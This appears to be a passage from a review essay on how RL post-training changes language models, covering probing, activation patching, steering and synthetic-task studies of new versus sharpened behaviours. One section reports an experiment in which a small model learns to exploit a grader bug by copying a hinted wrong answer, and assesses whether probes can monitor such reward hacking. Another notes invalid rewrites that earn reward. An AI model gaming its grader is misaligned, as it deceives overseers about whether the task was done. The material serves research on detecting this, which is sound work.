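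A large F means that groups such as "X to move" and "O to move" sit far apart along that axis. But t-SNE's axes have no fixed meaning, because the method places points based on the distances between them, and rotating the map doesn't change those distances. If two groups form separate clusters on the left and right, F is very large along the horizontal axis. Rotating the map by 90 degrees reduces F along that axis to almost nothing, even though the model hasn't changed. Because each checkpoint gets its own map, some of the changes in F could come from differences in orientation.

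Two further checks help somewhat. The first groups nearby points on the map into clusters and measures how well the clusters match each property, which doesn't depend on the map's orientation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match fell from 0.70 to 0.36 for turn and rose from 0.48 to 0.62 for stage. The rise for stage is much smaller than the eightfold rise in F. This check still depends on t-SNE, which can distort the distances between groups that are far apart.

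The other check uses the raw activations instead of the t-SNE map. It finds the direction along which they vary most and measures how much of that variation each property explains. The share explained by whose turn it is fell from 15.1% to 6.2%, while the share explained by game stage stayed near 20%. This confirms that turn became less prominent in the middle layers, but the growing prominence of game stage appears only in analyses that use t-SNE. Nagar and Tan nonetheless say that the check reproduces the direction of their result.

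### Impossible boards and late patches

Nagar and Tan also showed the models boards that can't occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards with an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer, yet the models responded to them with ordinary moves. Nagar and Tan present this only as an illustration of models apparently having information they don't use. Counting the pieces is enough to recognise many impossible boards, so the probes needn't have found any representation of the rules, and training never rewarded the models for pointing out an impossible board.

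An experiment to find the layer at which the model selects its move used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B was run on one board, with its activation at the answer position replaced by the activation from the other. With the replacement at layer 25 of 28, the model output the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without it. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't change the model's behaviour.

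The high figure at layer 25 is weak evidence on its own, as it would be for any patch so close to the output. The lack of effect up to layer 21 is more informative, because it suggests that the choice of move reaches the answer position only in the last quarter of the network. The model may still have computed the move earlier, at other tokens, and attention may have moved the result to the answer position late.

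In one control, the activation came from an unrelated board, and the model chose that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. This is puzzling, because if the activation at layer 25 simply held the chosen move, it should have carried the move over from any board. Perhaps the answer still depends partly on later attention to the original prompt, which would be compatible with the patch only when the two boards are nearly the same. The experiment used only the trained model, so it can't show whether RL changed where the decision is made.

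Nagar and Tan also steered the model along the direction for whose turn it is. This didn't make it switch between X's and O's move codes at any of six layers. They conclude that the reorganised middle layers don't drive the move by themselves. They don't report the same test for the stage of the game, the property that RL supposedly made more prominent.

### Before the answer begins and after it

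The Tic-Tac-Toe probes read the model before it starts to write, so they miss anything that develops in the reasoning. *Reasoning as State Transition*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RL-REPLACE, covers both stages. They trained probes to read the correct answer to a problem from the final layer, first when the model was given only the problem and then with more and more of the written solution.

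Their main comparison covers seven Qwen2.5 models, each with 7 billion parameters, at different stages of training. The tasks are two kinds of logic puzzle, MATH problems with proposed answers to judge, and factual questions as a control. The table gives the largest improvement, in percentage points, over the base model by any of the other six.

| Task | Probe before the answer | Written answer |
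|---|---|---|
| Hard house puzzles, true or false | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| Hard chains of deductions, true or false | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| MATH, true or false | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, choice of two answers | 12.1 | 54.3 |
| Factual questions, choice of two answers | 4.2 | 32.2 |

The probe gains were always less than a quarter of the gains in written answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that further training barely improves the solution a model has formed by the time it finishes reading the problem.

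Some of the gain in written answers probably comes from better formatting, which exaggerates the contrast. On MATH problems with two possible answers, accuracy rose by 54.3 points, so the base model scored below 46%, worse than guessing. Many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. The large gain on factual questions, which need little reasoning, also suggests that formatting improved.

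The probes are also more powerful than ordinary ones. Each consists of a linear classifier, special tokens and a small adjustment to the model's embeddings, all trained on up to 20,000 examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether the probe could solve the tasks by itself by attaching it to a model with random weights. On most tasks it did little better than guessing. But on two versions of the deduction task with four options, it scored 55% and 57%, compared with 25% for guessing, so part of the probe's score on those versions doesn't come from what the model learned.

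As the models wrote out their solutions, the correct answer became easier for probes to read on the harder reasoning tasks and stayed about equally readable on the factual questions. It became harder to read on easy deductions, where probes could already read it almost perfectly. On the harder tasks, the answer was nearly as readable in all the models at the start, but by the end it was most readable in those with the strongest reasoning training.

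A model's final state could improve because training changed how the model processes its reasoning, or only because the model writes better reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this by giving the same instruction-tuned model solutions written by different models. How easily the answer could be read from the final state depended mostly on which model had written the solution. When the model read a solution by a distilled reasoning model, its final state resembled that model's. Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 also improved the final state of the plain base model. Rows of dots, solutions to unrelated problems and repetitions of the question didn't help, so extra computation alone can't explain the effect.

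This is good evidence that the written text causes most of the change in the activations. It fits the experiments with openings and borrowed tokens, and it may help explain why the probes for planted mistakes stayed flat. Those probes compared responses to the same kinds of mistake, so they would largely miss any improvement that came from the model writing better steps in the first place.

The evidence is weaker for RL in particular. Only one of the three reasoning models at this size, SimpleRL, learned its reasoning through RL alone. The other two learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and they did better than SimpleRL on both written answers and probes. The experiments with exchanged solutions used text from the base, instruction-tuned and distilled models and from DeepSeek-R1. Repeating them with solutions exchanged between a base model and its RL version would show how much of the gain from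 RL comes from the solution text.

### Watching for reward hacking

If probes can follow a model through training, developers might use them to catch reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model had to add and subtract a series of numbers. The grader had a deliberate bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

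At first the model never found the bug, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then added the wrong but accepted number to the prompt as a hint, included an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. Its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

A probe on the average activation over the answer detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but a simple program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe would have been more useful if it had predicted copying before the model wrote anything, but at the last token of the prompt its AUROC was only 0.565. This may be partly unavoidable, because when a model answers the same prompt honestly on one try and copies on the next, the activation before the answer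 is identical, so no probe on it can tell the two apart.

A probe used as a monitor would also have to keep working as the model changes. This probe came from a checkpoint that had already learned to copy, and the frozen probe in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment lost 15 points over one RL run. Developers would therefore need fresh labelled examples during training, and if they can reliably label hacks, they may not need the probe.

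Probes should be most useful when a hack looks like honest work. The experimenter tried to produce such a hack by requiring at least four lines of working without checking whether they were correct, so the model could have written false steps that led to the hinted number. The model did the sums properly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, which left no disguised hack to test the probe on.

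## Small artificial tasks where the model must learn something new

A behaviour that looks new after RL may only have been rare before it. To tell new behaviours from rare ones, several groups have trained small models from scratch on artificial data they wrote themselves. They know which behaviours the data contained and how often each appeared, so they can study what RL does when the behaviour a task requires is rare or missing. By contrast, the Tic-Tac-Toe models that Nagar and Tan examined had already had ordinary pretraining.

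### When to give up on a key

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text game in which obstacles block the exit from a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but on a small share of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. The game prints "nothing" after every failure, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

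If a share v of locks has changed, the right belief that this one has changed, after k failures of the key, is:

belief = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

With v = 0.05, the belief is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, using the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief), and using the hammer wins with probability equal to the belief. The hammer is therefore the better choice once the belief passes 44%, which happens after two failures.

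Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained models with 10.7 million parameters on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with a probability equal to this belief. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer with a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO, with a reward for leaving the room in time, changed these probabilities to 10% and 77%. RL made the models more likely to choose the better tool in both cases, but they already tried both tools often before RL.

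They then made the right switch rare by having a second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, play most of the training games. Depending on the mix of players, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the training data were switches after two failures. Of 210 RL runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. No run learned the switch when it made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer. In those runs, RL made the switch even rarer because the key kept earning rewards.

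### Counting groups that contain a success

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If p is the chance that one attempt makes the switch and wins, then:

chance that a group of G attempts contains a success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

Adding up this chance over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. A standard run had 102,400 attempts, and the switch could succeed only on the roughly 5% of problems with a changed lock. The table shows what would happen if p were 0.02 on those problems.

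| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups with a changed lock | Chance that each contains a success | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 7.8% | 99 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 72.6% | 58 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 99.4% | 20 |

Each row has the same expected number of winning attempts, about 102. With large groups, many of these wins fall in a group that already has a win, so they add little.

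Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that a run takes off if it learns more than half of the nine rules. They fitted this curve to 400 runs, where D is the expected number of successful groups:

chance of taking off = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

The chance is about 10% at D = 10, 50% at D = 35 and 90% at D = 80. For the three rows of the table, it is 96%, 76% and 25%. In the real runs with the most common version of the switch, 9 of 10 took off with groups of 4, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

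Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the last figure from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10, so a repeated problem counts as a new chance to succeed. More training also helped the model learn the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. With four or eight times the usual amount of training, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the 15.1 expected from the curve. This match is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because the 400 runs used to fit it appear to include these 20.

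Better evidence comes from another 840 runs, in which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model. Under every recipe, the number of successful groups was a better predictor of which runs took off than the number of winning attempts or of distinct problems solved. The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this game and the original recipe. A lower learning rate multiplied it by two to three, and a strong penalty for drifting from the base model multiplied it by about one and a half.

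The distinction between sharpening an old behaviour and discovering a rare one therefore depends partly on the training budget. The same base model can fail to learn a behaviour in a short run but learn it in a longer one, which may explain some of the conflicting pass@k results in real models.

### One habit for nine rules

The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that the nine rules share a mechanism. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues propose that success on any rule strengthens the same habit of trying the other tool after a failure. They write that they haven't looked inside the models.

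The training data suggest a more specific explanation. One of two scripted players played each game from start to finish, so a model could predict the moves better by working out which player it was watching. RL might only have made the model act more like the player that switched early, much as the "Okay" cue selects a deliberate way of answering in Olmo-3-7B. If so, RL made a rare behaviour common rather than teaching the model a new one.

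Even if all nine rules share one mechanism, it could be spread through the whole network. These models would be unusually easy to test because each has only 6 layers, with 6 attention heads per layer. An experimenter could copy each head and each MLP from a successful run into its base model, measure the change in the logit difference between hammer and key, and then restore the base weights in the RL model one component at a time. Failed runs from the same base model would be good controls. The habit would be local if copying one or two components into the base model produced it on all nine rules, and if restoring their base weights in the RL model removed it.

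### Shortcuts that the training data never showed

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task that a model can't solve with the strategy it learned in pretraining. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. The researchers pretrained a 12-layer model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, the model had to contract a long string to the right letter.

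Contracted one step at a time, *ndiq* becomes *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*. Two kinds of shortcut are also valid, but the pretraining data contained neither. A parallel contraction does two independent steps at once, turning *ndiq* straight into *qs*. A macro contraction combines steps that depend on each other, such as turning *nds* into *a* without writing *qs*.

The model had 256 tokens for each answer. That is enough to write out every step at Difficulty 1, but it is one step short at Difficulty 2 and two steps short at Difficulty 3, so the model can solve those problems only by skipping steps. RL training used these three levels, and the tests added Difficulties 4 and 5. Each of these had 16 problems, and the base model solved none of them in 1,024 tries per problem. No success in 16,384 tries at one level means the average success rate there is probably below 1 in 5,000. After GRPO, the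 model solved problems at both levels within 16 tries.

GRPO first made the model better at single steps. Macro contractions began to rise after about 5,000 training steps and overtook single contractions at around 12,500. Parallel contractions grew later. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

This is strong evidence that RL can build a strategy that the base model doesn't have in any usable form. The base model may still have used individual shortcuts occasionally, though. It solved 3 of the 16 problems at Difficulty 2 in 1,024 tries, which was possible only by skipping a step, validly or not. RL also had plenty of successes to learn from at Difficulty 1, so it never had to start from problems with no successes.

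Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the current model in the same way but trains the model to imitate only the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many more invalid rewrites, which can earn reward because the grader checks only the format and the final letter.

The reason seems to be that GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem succeed, and some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, GRPO encourages or discourages that step according to the sign of:

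k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

If two of four answers succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the fraction of successes containing it minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5. GRPO therefore discourages the rewrite, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it as part of the successful answer. GRPO doesn't directly reward valid steps, so it would also reinforce an invalid rewrite that reliably led to the right letter.

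The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. In one control, Abdulsalam and colleagues kept contractions about as common in that data but made them follow one another less often, and RL then produced far fewer shortcuts. RL seems to form shortcuts by compressing long runs of single contractions.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the gates meaningless names, then used supervised training to teach the model what each gate does and how to remove one at a time. At four levels where removing gates one at a time didn't fit, GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 tries. The starting model rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 tries. One shortcut that RL didn't require, but that was similar to ones it did, worked on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied. A different kind of simplification worked on none of 11. So RL taught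 operations that carry over to new variables and similar cases, but not Boolean simplification in general. This is weaker evidence of novelty than the grammar result, because Qwen3-4B had probably seen a lot of Boolean algebra in pretraining and may have connected the renamed gates to it.

All of this evidence comes from the written steps, and Abdulsalam and colleagues report no analysis of activations or weights. When the model writes *a* directly after *nds*, it may still compute *qs* internally, or it may have memorised the shortcut as a new rule. A probe could test for the unwritten *qs*, and patching in a different intermediate string would show whether the model uses it. A frozen SAE like the one Du and colleagues designed to detect new features might show whether each shortcut gets its own feature. An experimenter could also restore the base weights in one layer at a time. If restoring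 one or two layers removed the shortcuts but left single contractions intact, that would be good evidence that the change is local.

### How close the base model has to be

Other controlled experiments show how much of the new behaviour the base model must already be able to produce. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. RL never raised pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. RL on much easier or much harder problems was less effective.

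The same paper also tested whether RL could transfer a skill to a new setting, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. RL failed when two-operation problems in the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, RL produced correct solutions with as many as 20 operations. But 1% of a 10-billion-token dataset is 100 million tokens, so the model may have needed a great many examples.

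*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability a chess model gave each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. A simple sharpening of the old probabilities fitted these changes only moderately well. A model will still try a move with a 4% probability fairly often, so most of the rises from below 5% may be closer to the rare switch than to a new strategy.

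Neither group examined its models' internal computations. Shen, Li and colleagues call part of their work a mechanism analysis, but it covers move probabilities and written lines of play. Restoring the base weights layer by layer would help here too, especially if experimenters scored newly solved problems separately from those the model could solve before RL. If the same few layers mattered for both, RL might be extending an existing computation instead of adding a new one.

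### Rewarding partial progress

The success count depends on the reward being all or nothing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared this sparse reward with a dense one, which also gives credit for getting close. They used public models whose pretraining data they didn't know, but they measured how often each model produced the target before RL.

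In one task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation. The dense reward was higher when fewer letters of the output had to change to match the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation 0.48% of the time before RL, 10.0% after RL with the sparse reward and 48.8% with the dense one. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.5%, reached 99.9% with the sparse reward alone. Qwen3-8B didn't learn the quotation with either reward. It had produced the quotation in none of 10,000 samples before RL and still scored 0% afterwards.

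The other task was a single AIME problem, the one in which RL-REPLACE wrote "Wait" and corrected 118 to 117. Here the dense reward came from a second language model, which gave credit for five steps of the solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of tries before RL, 10.2% after RL with the sparse reward and 92.2% with the dense one. At a 3.9% success rate, a group of eight tries has a 27% chance of containing a success, so the sparse reward did give the model something to learn from, and a longer run with it might have done better.

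The dense reward also gave the model information about the solution, since Clay and colleagues had to know the five steps to write the reward. They trained and tested on one problem, so the model may have learned this derivation without getting better at similar problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested a reward for correct steps more broadly, and it raised accuracy by a more modest 4 to 5% on problems longer than those used in RL.

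Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model away from the correct answer, 117, until it never gave that answer. Training this version with the dense reward raised its average reward to about 0.6, but it still never gave 117. They interpret the increase as the model relearning the intermediate steps. Answering 118 would also earn exactly 0.6, so the model may have learned to stop one correction short.

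Clay and colleagues tracked the models' output probabilities, not their internal computations. For the film quotation, a quick first test would be to give the base model the opening words and see whether it completes the line. If it does, RL may have needed to change only the opening. For the AIME problem, swapping tokens between the base model and the densely trained one would show how many token choices the gain depends on. Grafting single layers between the two models, in both directions, would show whether the gain depends on only a few layers. Equally large updates from training on an unrelated problem would serve as a control for the grafts.
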